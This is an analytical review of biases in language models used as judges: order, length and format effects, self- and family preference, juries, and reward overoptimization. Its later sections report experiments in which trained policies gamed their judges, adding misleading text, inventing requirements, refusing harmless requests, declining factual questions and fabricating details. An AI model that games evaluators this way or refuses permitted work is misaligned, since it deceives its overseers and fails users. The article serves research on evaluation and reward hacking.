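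*Auditing the Judge* corrects verdicts after they are made, using a regression that subtracts the estimated effect of each surface feature. EconoTimes reports that this corrected about 31.8% of the shifts the biases had caused, leaving about two thirds in place. Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before the judge sees the answers. That seems sensible where formatting isn't part of the task, but it wasn't one of the methods he measured.

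These remedies matter most for length and format, because swapping the order can't remove a preference for features of the answers themselves.

### What has changed in newer judges

Order effects have shrunk in the best judges. Norman and colleagues cite flip rates of 25 to 50% from earlier studies, compared with less than 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The studies used different pairs, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. Small models still do badly. On 1,120 pairs in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the verdict failed to reverse properly after a swap in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B, compared with an expected 50% for a judge that picks winners at random.

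Recent judges can still change their verdicts when the two answers are swapped. GPT-5.4-mini and MiniMax M2.7, both released in March 2026, did so on 14% and 18% of MT-Bench pairs. Order also affected at least one in ten of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on MT-Bench, since Soumik's swap method raised its share of ties from 3% to 14%. Soumik calls position bias negligible in all five of his judges because none had a score above 0.04 when both answers were identical, but that test can miss position bias because a tie is the obvious verdict on identical answers.

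The evidence of progress is weaker for length. Yang, Hou and Yang added the same harmless padding to answers in LLMBar and found that their measure of verbosity bias fell from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. The flip rate also fell, from 32% to between 12% and 15%. Accuracy and the flip rate had a correlation of −0.957 across eight judges, partly because a judge that flips on a pair with a known winner must be wrong in one of the two orders.

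These experiments show no clear decline in format bias. Soumik and the RAND researchers used judges from 2025 or earlier. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which tests 12 biases, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, was still highly susceptible to several. Google's guidance for developers in October 2026 still warned about order, length and formatting, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. It is still unclear whether the strongest judges of late 2026 favour markdown.

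## Whether judges favour their own and related models' outputs

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above an equally good output from another model. Family preference is the same tendency towards models from the judge's developer or lineage. Either could mislead a developer who uses a frontier model to check a smaller one, because both may come from the same company or the smaller one may have been trained on the larger one's answers. A judge that favours headings and long explanations also helps every model that writes that way, often including itself.

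### Recognizing one's own text

Much of this research starts from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers had judges such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by other models and by people. They also tested how well each judge could identify its own summaries, and found that the better a judge did this, the more strongly it preferred them.

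The correlation between how well judges recognize their own text and how strongly they favour it suggests that recognition causes the preference, but can't establish this. A model with an unusual style would easily recognize its own text, and it might also favour that style in anyone's writing.

A more basic difficulty is that a strong model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. If GPT-4 picks its own summary over a weak model's 90% of the time, and its summary is better 90% of the time, that rate is not evidence of bias.

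### Earned and unearned votes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the votes a judge's answers earn from the ones they don't. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, according to an answer key, a test program or a group of other models. Let v₁ be the average probability that the judge votes for itself in those comparisons, and v₀ the same probability when its own answer is worse. The bias is the votes the judge gives itself minus the votes it deserves:

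bias = a·v₁ + (1 − a)·v₀ − a = (1 − a)·v₀ − a·(1 − v₁)

Suppose a judge's answer is better in 70% of comparisons, and the judge votes for itself with probability 0.9 when its answer is better and 0.4 when it is worse. It gives itself 75% of the votes (0.63 + 0.12), so its bias is 0.05. The bias is small because the 7 points it wrongly gives its opponents offset most of the 12 points it wrongly gives itself.

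Any self-preference would show in the unearned votes, but not all of those votes come from it. As the finance questions showed, a judge often can't grade answers to a question it got wrong, so it may vote for a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replace the judge's losing answer with another model's answer that lost to the same opponent. If the judge in the example votes for these replacements with probability 0.35, only 0.05 of its 0.4 probability of voting for its own losing answer comes from the answer being its own. Since it loses 30% of comparisons, that excess adds 1.5 percentage points to its share of all votes.

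Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries. According to their abstract, the findings that remain statistically significant cover 89.6% of the measured self-preference, but according to their introduction, the judges' uncertainty accounts for that 89.6%. The results table supports the introduction. Of its 54 combinations of judge and task, 50 are outside news summaries, and in those 50, subtracting the control reduced the judge's preference for its own losing answers by an average of 89.6%.

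That average understates the remaining self-preference of some judges. In several combinations, the judge was less likely to vote for its own losing answers than for other models' losing answers. This counts as a fall of more than 100% and offsets smaller falls in other combinations. Self-preference remained statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations. In those 28, the judges voted for their own losing answers with an average probability of about 0.41, and about 0.10 of that remained after the control, so self-preference accounts for roughly a quarter of these votes.

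None of the news-summary results still showed self-preference. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own losing summaries about half the time, but for other models' losing summaries 67% to 70% of the time. This removes much of the original evidence for self-preference, but it doesn't show that these judges were biased against their own summaries. The models substituted for GPT-4 included Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which are both newer, and their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's.

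### Larger judges

Most of the judges in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a current frontier model. It therefore matters whether the remaining bias grows with a model's size. For the Qwen 2.5 models it mostly does. The table shows how many percentage points more often each judge voted for its own losing answers than for other models':

| Qwen 2.5 judge | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (MBPP+) | Chat (AlpacaEval) |
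|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 2.8 | −1.5 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| 7B | 10.3 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| 14B | 12.9 | −2.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 32B | 17.1 | 12.4 | 0.5 | 11.9 |
| 72B | 19.3 | 20.0 | 10.3 | not tested |

The Llama models show a similar rise on general knowledge and programming, but no self-preference on mathematics at any size. The mathematics figures are the least reliable, because the 72B judge's figure is based on an average of only 20 wrong answers.

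Part of the rise may come from the control. A large model's wrong answer is probably more convincing than a small model's wrong answer to the same question, and a judge could prefer it for that reason. Roytburg and colleagues reran the comparison with only the two models closest to each judge in accuracy. Averaged over the three tasks with answer keys or tests, the excess fell from 11.6 points to 3.9 for the 32B judge, and from 12.8 to 7.9 for the 72B judge. But when they used only wrong answers that reached the same conclusion as the judge's own, the 32B judge still had an excess of 11.8 points. Those answers differ only in reasoning and wording, so the judge seems to favour its own way of arguing. These results give good reason to test frontier judges for self-preference, but they can't show how strong it is in those judges.

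### Answers of equal quality

Another way to separate bias from quality is to compare only answers that are equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, using 20 models and 100 chat questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

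The researchers calculated how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted a baseline calculated from its verdicts on pairs of answers by other models. Scores ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. LongCat chose its own answer in 74% of the pairs and Claude in 19%. Seventeen of the 20 models had scores significantly different from zero, and nine of those 17 disfavoured their own answers.

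These figures depend on the two scoring models being right about which answers are equally good. Their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66 and differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Three people also sorted 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic ones on 79.8% of pairs. That is a respectable result because the researchers had deliberately chosen close cases, but it leaves the remaining pairs in doubt.

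Errors of this kind could make a judge appear biased for or against its own answers when it is not. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's style of answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is right to prefer the other model's answer, but the method counts that preference as bias against its own answers. The figure of −0.229 is therefore weak evidence that Claude underrates its own answers.

The baseline has a different problem. Yang and colleagues intend it to remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, so that only a preference for the judge's own work remains. They take pairs of answers by two other models, X and Y, name one of the two as the target, and count how often the judge picks the target in both orders. But they count each pair both ways, once with X as the target and once with Y. If the judge picks X in both orders, the pair scores 1 and then 0, an average of one half. The same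 happens if it picks Y in both orders. If its verdict changes with the order, the pair scores 0 both times. So for a judge whose verdicts are stable on a share s of these pairs:

baseline = s / 2

The baseline measures how often the judge's verdicts survive a swap, but it doesn't reflect the reasons for those verdicts. Suppose a judge writes in bullet points and, between two otherwise equal answers, always prefers the bulleted one. Against rivals who write plain prose, it would choose its own answer every time. Its baseline could be at most 0.5, so the method would report a self-preference of at least +0.5, even though the judge ignores who wrote the answers. LongCat's +0.307 could have the same cause.

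Some of the detailed results are also hard to reconcile with the overall figures. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B has an overall figure of +0.124, but its figures are +0.336 for text generation, +0.466 for information and +0.540 for explanation. Those three kinds of task make up 86 of the 100 questions, so the overall figure should be far higher.

For a developer, though, a judge's preference for its own style is as harmful as a preference for its own work, because both raise that model's score. Yang and colleagues reduced the measured preference by asking each judge to compare relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately before it decided. In the four models that favoured themselves most, the preference fell by 31.5% on average, and much of that improvement came from LongCat, where it fell by 70%. Asking a judge to reason before its verdict was less useful and sometimes raised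 the preference slightly. Roytburg and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from reasoning.

### Different judges, same answer

Researchers can avoid matching answers by quality if they give the same answer to several judges, because its quality is then the same for every judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven.

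All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The table shows six of them. The average ranks in the middle columns follow from the win rates that the study reports, and 1 is the best rank:

| Judge | Rank from the author | Rank from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.66 | 2.22 |
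| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.08 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.89 | 6.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol usually ranked its own answer first or second, while the other judges ranked it in the middle. The Qwen models ranked their own answers near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges did, which counting only wins would not have shown.

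The differences don't rank the judges fairly by bias. Claude Opus 5 put itself first almost every time, and the other judges placed it second on average, so its difference could not be much above 1. The average difference of 1.22 also slightly overstates the bias. When a judge moves its own answer up, it pushes the other seven down, which lowers the average rank those answers get from judges other than their own. If each judge raises its own answer by d places, the measured difference is d + d/7, so 1.22 corresponds to an actual lift of about 1.07 places.

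It is also unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol or the other seven models are right when they disagree. Ansari and colleagues haven't finished their comparison with physicians, so the standard is the average opinion of those seven models. A model presumably writes the kind of answer it considers good, and GPT-5.6 Sol may sometimes be right about its own answer when the others are wrong. Even so, the experiment shows that verdicts depend on which model wrote the answer, so a model is a poor choice as the only judge between its own answers and a rival's.

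### Favouring relatives

Each developer in the medical study had two models, so Ansari and colleagues could also look for family preference. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other developers did. The researchers say they can't separate this from self-preference, because the figure includes each judge's verdict on its own answer. If it is a plain average, however, the two published figures are enough to separate them. Let e be the lift that a judge gives its own answer and s the lift it gives its sibling's, both relative to judges from other developers. One of the seven outside judges in the self-preference figure is the sibling, so:

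(e + s) / 2 = 1.27 and e − s/7 = 1.22

The solution is e ≈ 1.4 and s ≈ 1.2. On this estimate, judges favour answers from the same company's other models nearly as much as their own, so a developer gains little by having one of those models judge instead.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether judges favour models from their own family, without having any judge grade its own text. They used four older families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared answers from all four on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments.

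Their results show how easily a judge from a strong family can look more biased than it is. The Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points, measured against the share of available votes that the other judges gave the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% and the other judges gave them 54.4%, while the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the other judges gave them 42.1%. On the same measure, the Gemma judge favoured its own family by 8.4 points and the Llama judge by 3.4. Comparing each judge's votes for its own family with its votes for the other families would make Qwen look heavily biased (62.0% against 46.0%) and Yi fair (49.7% against 50.1%), because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst.

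Two human annotators labelled some of the pairs, and adding their labels to the analysis did not reduce the effect. The labels are independent of the judges, although they are a noisy measure of quality, since the annotators agreed on only about two thirds of the items.

The average lift of 6.7 points may be too low, because 55% of the verdicts changed with the order of the answers and Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties. Among pairs with a stable verdict, the average lift was 21 points. That higher figure is probably too high, because selecting stable verdicts also changes the mix of judges and questions. Newer judges should give fewer order-dependent verdicts, since *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias has almost disappeared from this year's judges.

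### Rubrics and checkable criteria

Rubrics might reduce self-preference, because deciding whether an answer meets a stated criterion is less subjective than judging its overall quality. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with 12 judges in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They measured how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. The rate for the judge's own answers divided by the rate for unrelated models' answers gives a ratio, where 1 means no self-preference.

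On IFEval, where a program can check instructions such as "no commas", the ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 judges, but mostly by so little that chance could explain it. The ratios were much higher on LiveCodeBench, where the judge reads a program and predicts whether it will pass each test. GPT-5's ratio was 20. Overall, 97% of its verdicts were correct, but it was far more likely to miss a failure in its own program than in another model's.

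Some of that may be repeated misunderstanding rather than favouritism, since a model that misunderstood the problem when it wrote the program may misunderstand it in the same way when it checks the program. Pombal and colleagues compared programs that were about equally hard to judge, and GPT-5's ratio still ranged from 7 to 15 in the groups that included its own failed programs. This controls for difficulty but not for repeated misunderstanding. A more informative test would compare GPT-5's verdicts on its own programs with its verdicts on other models' programs that fail the same tests. Either cause gives a developer who needs to know whether the code works a good reason to run the tests.

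On HealthBench, the researchers estimated how much self-preference shifts a model's overall score. They adjusted for each judge's general strictness and used a majority vote of five models as the standard. Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by about 11 points out of 100, GPT-5 by 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5, while Llama 4 Maverick lowered its own slightly. Gemma was the smallest judge and one of the least accurate, so GPT-5's figure is a better guide to the effect with a strong judge. A shift of 4.6 points could still change the ranking of models with close scores.

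Judges did not always favour models from their own family. Gemma 3 4B also raised the scores of two larger Gemma models, by 8.5 and 5.8 points, but GPT-5 lowered the score of the related open model gpt-oss-120B by 1.5 points. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and on criteria that deduct points, than on criteria about accuracy.

The same judge can favour itself on one task and not on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a ratio of 1.71 on programming and 0.90 on health conversations. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found self-preference across several subjects in five of six judges. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, with a result near zero. Opposite biases can cancel out in an average over many subjects, so a developer should test a judge on the task it will be used for.

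### Recognition or familiar style

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 elements for a story from a fixed list of 200 sentences that none of them had written. Each model did this 30 times, and the models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. The selections differed enough between models that a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had made a selection 51% of the time.

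Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.003 points. When they allowed each judge to have its own bias, they again found no significant average self-preference, but they estimated that the biases varied between judges by about half a point. Some judges may therefore still have favoured their own selections while others marked their own down.

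Labels had a clearer effect. The judge scored a selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt described it as the judge's own than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, whether or not the label was true. With written research proposals, the same labels changed the overall score by 0.2 points on a scale of 1 to 10.

By contrast, when Ansari and colleagues showed judges which model had written each medical answer, the average lift fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. One likely reason for the difference is that they showed model names, which a model can't always identify as its own, while Chae and colleagues told the judge that the work was its own. Developers should avoid telling a model this, for example when it reviews and revises its own draft, but hiding model names in a comparison does little to reduce the bias that Ansari and colleagues measured.

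That bias probably comes mostly from familiar style. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) linked self-preference to text that the judge finds easy to predict. Awuni and colleagues measured predictability across families and found that a judge gave each word fragment about twice the probability, on average, when the answer came from its own family. When they added predictability to their statistical model, the effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%. Good answers may also be easier to predict, so they rightly don't claim that predictability causes 61% of the preference.

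Chae and colleagues doubt that familiarity explains self-preference. They argue that a model should find its own selections the most familiar, so familiarity should have produced self-preference in their experiment too. But every selection used sentences from the same list, so no judge was reading its own wording. Their result fits the idea that judges respond to familiar wording and show much less self-preference without it.

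### Models trained on the judge's answers

If judges favour text that resembles their own, a model can benefit without belonging to the judge's family. Developers often train a smaller model on example answers written by a strong one, and the smaller model learns some of the strong model's phrasing and layout along with the content. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the strong model also serves as the judge. According to Pombal and colleagues' summary, it found that judges can favour models trained on synthetic data the judges generated.

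This bias is a serious problem for a reference evaluator because it can make training look more successful than it was. Suppose training on the teacher's answers improves the student's true quality by 3 points and also makes its style more like the teacher's, which raises the teacher's score for it by another 4. The measured gain is then 7 points, 4 of which come from the increase in bias during training. A judge that wasn't used to produce the training data would be a useful check.

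It may be hard to find a judge that is unrelated in every sense to the model it evaluates, even when the two have different brand names. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges favour models that are functionally similar to them, so the bias extends beyond a judge's own outputs. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most models are related to some degree, through similar training data or because one learned from another's outputs.

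### Panels from several developers

The usual remedy is to use a panel of judges, as Verga, Hofstatter and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. According to Awuni and colleagues, diverse juries can outperform individual judges. The simplest benefit of a panel is that averaging dilutes the effect of a judge favouring its own answers. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own medical answers 2.94 places higher than the other judges did, but in an average over eight judges, that moves its answer by only 0.37 places.

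Diluting each judge's bias in a panel doesn't make the panel neutral between candidates. Suppose judges from developers A, B and C each add 6 points to their own family's answers. In the panel's average, models from A, B and C each gain 2 points, and a model from developer D gains nothing. The panel ranks the first three fairly against each other but puts D's model 2 points behind. Adding a judge from D would fix this if all the judges had the same bias, but the medical study suggests that they don't. The developer could instead leave out any judge related to the candidate being scored, but different candidates would then face different judges, so the developer would also have to correct for how strict each judge is.

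Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five judges from different families on IFEval. A majority vote reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and was at least as accurate as each member alone. Including accurate judges helped more than including different families, so adding a weak model for diversity may not help much. Dropping the criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference further, but this makes the evaluation less useful if those criteria are the ones that matter most.

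The choice of judges can change a panel's result. Awuni and colleagues used as their standard a panel with one judge from each of the four model families they studied. When they used a panel with one judge related to one of the candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes changed. Family preference explains only part of that change, because judges also disagree for other reasons. A Gemma-only panel differed from the standard in 58.3% of comparisons, but Gemma mostly chose whichever answer came first.

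A panel does least about errors that its members share. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, n judges are worth about this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 count as two independent judges, the figure in the title of Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). The formula describes random error, and using a panel does not reduce a bias that all nine judges share, such as a preference for markdown. Ansari and colleagues have yet to finish a comparison with physicians that would show whether the seven outside judges in their study share such a bias.

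## What happens when a model is optimized against a judge

A shared bias toward markdown among a panel's judges does more harm in training than in a benchmark, because training can spread markdown to nearly all of a model's answers. Researchers study such effects by optimizing a model against one evaluator, the proxy, and tracking its score from a second, the gold judge, which stands in for the true standard. Overoptimization begins when the proxy's score keeps rising but the gold judge's score levels off or falls.

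### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed this experiment because human preference labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. It has four steps:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters takes the place of people as the gold standard.
2. A language model writes pairs of answers, and the gold model marks the one it scores higher as preferred. This gives 100,000 comparisons.
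3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from these comparisons and serve as proxies.
4. The researchers optimize a language model, called the policy, against one proxy and track its score from the gold model.

The gold model is right by definition here, so any gap between the two scores comes from the proxy's errors.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved the policy from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

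KL = E[log π(y) − log π₀(y)]

Here y is an answer, π(y) is the probability that the optimized policy writes it, π₀(y) is the probability that the original policy writes it, and E is the average over the optimized policy's answers. KL is zero if the policy hasn't changed. With d = √KL, the average gold score R followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(a − b·d)  (best-of-n)

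R(d) = d(a − b·log d)  (reinforcement learning)

The original policy's average score counts as 0. The coefficient a describes how fast the gold score climbs at first, and b how strongly further optimization pulls it down. Both can vary with the proxy's size and training data, and each method has its own pair. For best-of-n, KL follows from the number of samples:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.3 (invented values). The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero, which is at d ≈ 1.67. This is a KL of 2.78, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 43 samples.

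| Samples (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Four samples are enough to reach nearly three quarters of the highest possible score, but most of it is gone at 60,000 samples. The proxy's score, however, rises with each row of the table.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 samples, and its predictions for up to 60,000 also held up.

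If the two methods had the same coefficients, the reinforcement learning curve would peak at d ≈ 10.3, or a KL of about 106. Their actual coefficients differ, so this doesn't predict the real peak, but reinforcement learning did use far more KL than best-of-n. KL is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimized.

Larger proxies had a smaller b. If b in the example fell from 0.3 to 0.15, the peak gold score would double to 1.67, but reaching it would take about 180,000 samples. The policy's size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

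Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mostly because of answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may usually be better among ordinary ones, and a proxy that learned this will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Simple random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a high score would still select for quality, though less efficiently.

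Later studies found similar regularities with other gold standards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4 to judge win rates. The reinforcement learning curve fitted those win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also accounted for how much preference data the proxy was trained on. Their formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their experiments, which used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard.

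Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that a curve can fit a gold score closely even if people would disagree with that score. They also warn that the curves might stop holding once policies could manipulate the evaluator, which they thought their own models were too weak to do.

### Reasoning judges and a gold score that keeps rising

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with a language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models were trained to predict its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score directly. Others were also trained on the gold judge's written reasoning, and they reasoned before giving a score. The researchers then used each judge to train three small policies with reinforcement learning.

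The judges that didn't reason produced the familiar pattern, in which most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while gpt-oss-120b's score for them peaked and then fell. A larger training judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but never prevented it. With the reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, so the problem didn't appear in these two scores.

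Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of the successful policies, trained from Llama 3.1 8B. The policy had largely stopped doing what users asked. It declined harmless requests, such as one for a short essay, and added text that led the judge to treat the refusal as correct. They rewrote the gold judge's prompt to guard against this pattern, but the judge, gpt-oss-120b, still didn't detect it.

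The outputs also misled a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons but scored only 39% on hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's much stronger o3. It too had learned to add misleading text, including invented requirements that GPT-4.1 mistook for the user's.

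The policies that scored highest with the gold judge hadn't learned to write better answers. The slow early rise may include some real improvement, but the researchers' reading of the outputs rules this out as the explanation for the final scores. It is less clear that such answers mislead judges in general, because gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, and the policies trained from two Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard.

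Why did the gold score fall with one kind of judge and rise with the other? Accuracy can't be the reason, as a comparison of five training judges makes clear. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha between the training judge and gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers:

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Peaks, then falls |
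| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 0.897 | Peaks, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.860 | Peaks, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.859 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.893 | Keeps rising |

The third and fourth judges agree with gpt-oss-120b equally well, but the policies trained against them had opposite results. The gold score kept rising only when the training judge had learned to reason like the gold judge. The most likely explanation is that the training judge also learned the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to mislead one could mislead the other. Liu and colleagues present the gold judge's reasoning as essential to an effective training judge. That is true if "effective" means producing a high gold score, but in this experiment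 the answers that earned high gold scores were useless.

### When the gold judge and the proxy are alike

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got nearly the opposite result with short stories. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had more votes. They trained smaller Qwen3 models on its verdicts, again with and without reasoning, and then used those models to train Qwen3 policies to write stories.

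At every size, the reasoning proxies agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only proxies did. But in seven of eight comparisons, the policies trained with the answer-only proxies reached higher peak ratings from the gold judge. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of direct comparisons. A proxy's accuracy was again a poor guide to its value in training. One reasoning proxy matched 79.2% of the gold judge's verdicts and a later version matched 82.3%, but the policy trained with the earlier version was rated higher.

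The two studies differ in subject matter and training methods, so they don't directly contradict each other. In both, the proxies that did better worked in the same way as the gold judge. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasoned before scoring, and the proxies trained on its reasoning did better. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge gave its verdict without reasoning, and the answer-only proxies did better. Both results may therefore partly measure how closely a proxy resembles the gold judge. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own study, that the gold judge and the answer-only proxies have preferences in common that people might not share. All their models come from the Qwen3 family, which makes common preferences more likely.

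The researchers also checked the result with a second judge, a larger Qwen3 model, in two of the eight settings. It preferred the answer-only side's stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which they call inconclusive. That leaves open which side is better, but it casts doubt on the size of the gold judge's preference. The gold judge's ratings imply that the answer-only side should have won about 69% of comparisons in one setting and 82% in the other, but with the second judge it won 43% and 63%. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers picked each policy at the moment when the gold judge rated it highest, which tends to exaggerate a lead.

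Another reason to doubt the ratings is that, in one setting, 94% of the stories from the top-rated answer-only policy began with the same line. Anyone who reads a dozen of these stories will notice the repetition, but a judge can't if it sees only two stories at a time.

### Several gold evaluators that agree

One apparent safeguard is to use more than one gold evaluator. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.1, which agreed with each other on 91.4% of pairs. Three outside judges, two Gemma 4 models and Claude Haiku 5.5, agreed with the average on 85 to 87% of pairs.

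To describe how much of a proxy's gain was real, the researchers used a capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in proxy score)

If the proxy's score rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold score by 1.2, the index is 0.4, meaning that the gold score rose 40% less than the proxy's. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the index ranged from 0.41 to 0.66 across four combinations of policy and proxy. In one run it was 0.07 at step 50, so most of the gap between the two scores appeared later. Proxies trained on more data were harder to exploit. With best-of-64 sampling, the average index was 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000.

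The gold score levelled off, whereas it fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a penalty on the policy for moving away from its starting point, and the gold score did fall a little more when they relaxed the penalty. Such a penalty may work mainly by stopping optimization early, as Gao and colleagues concluded from their own runs. It didn't prevent the fall in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

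A gold evaluator can detect problems only on the kinds of prompt researchers give it, so its score can stay level while a policy is seriously damaged. On separate test questions, policies trained against the Llama proxy mostly stopped answering plain factual questions and explained how to look the answer up instead. The Llama policy's share of unanswered questions rose from 21% to 98%. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and companies in at least 97% of tests. Yet on the usual evaluation prompts, the gold score never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

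Agreement between evaluators also can't rule out an error that they share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this with simple algebra. Leaving constant offsets aside, judge j's score for an answer is the answer's true quality q plus the judge's error eⱼ. Now suppose the true quality is lower by some amount h, and every judge's error is higher by h:

sⱼ = q + eⱼ = (q − h) + (eⱼ + h)

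The scores are identical in both cases, and so is every disagreement between the judges. Since h can differ from one answer to the next, it could represent a preference for confident wording or for bullet points. Researchers cannot detect h from the scores alone. They need outside evidence, such as an answer key or human labels, or further assumptions about the errors.

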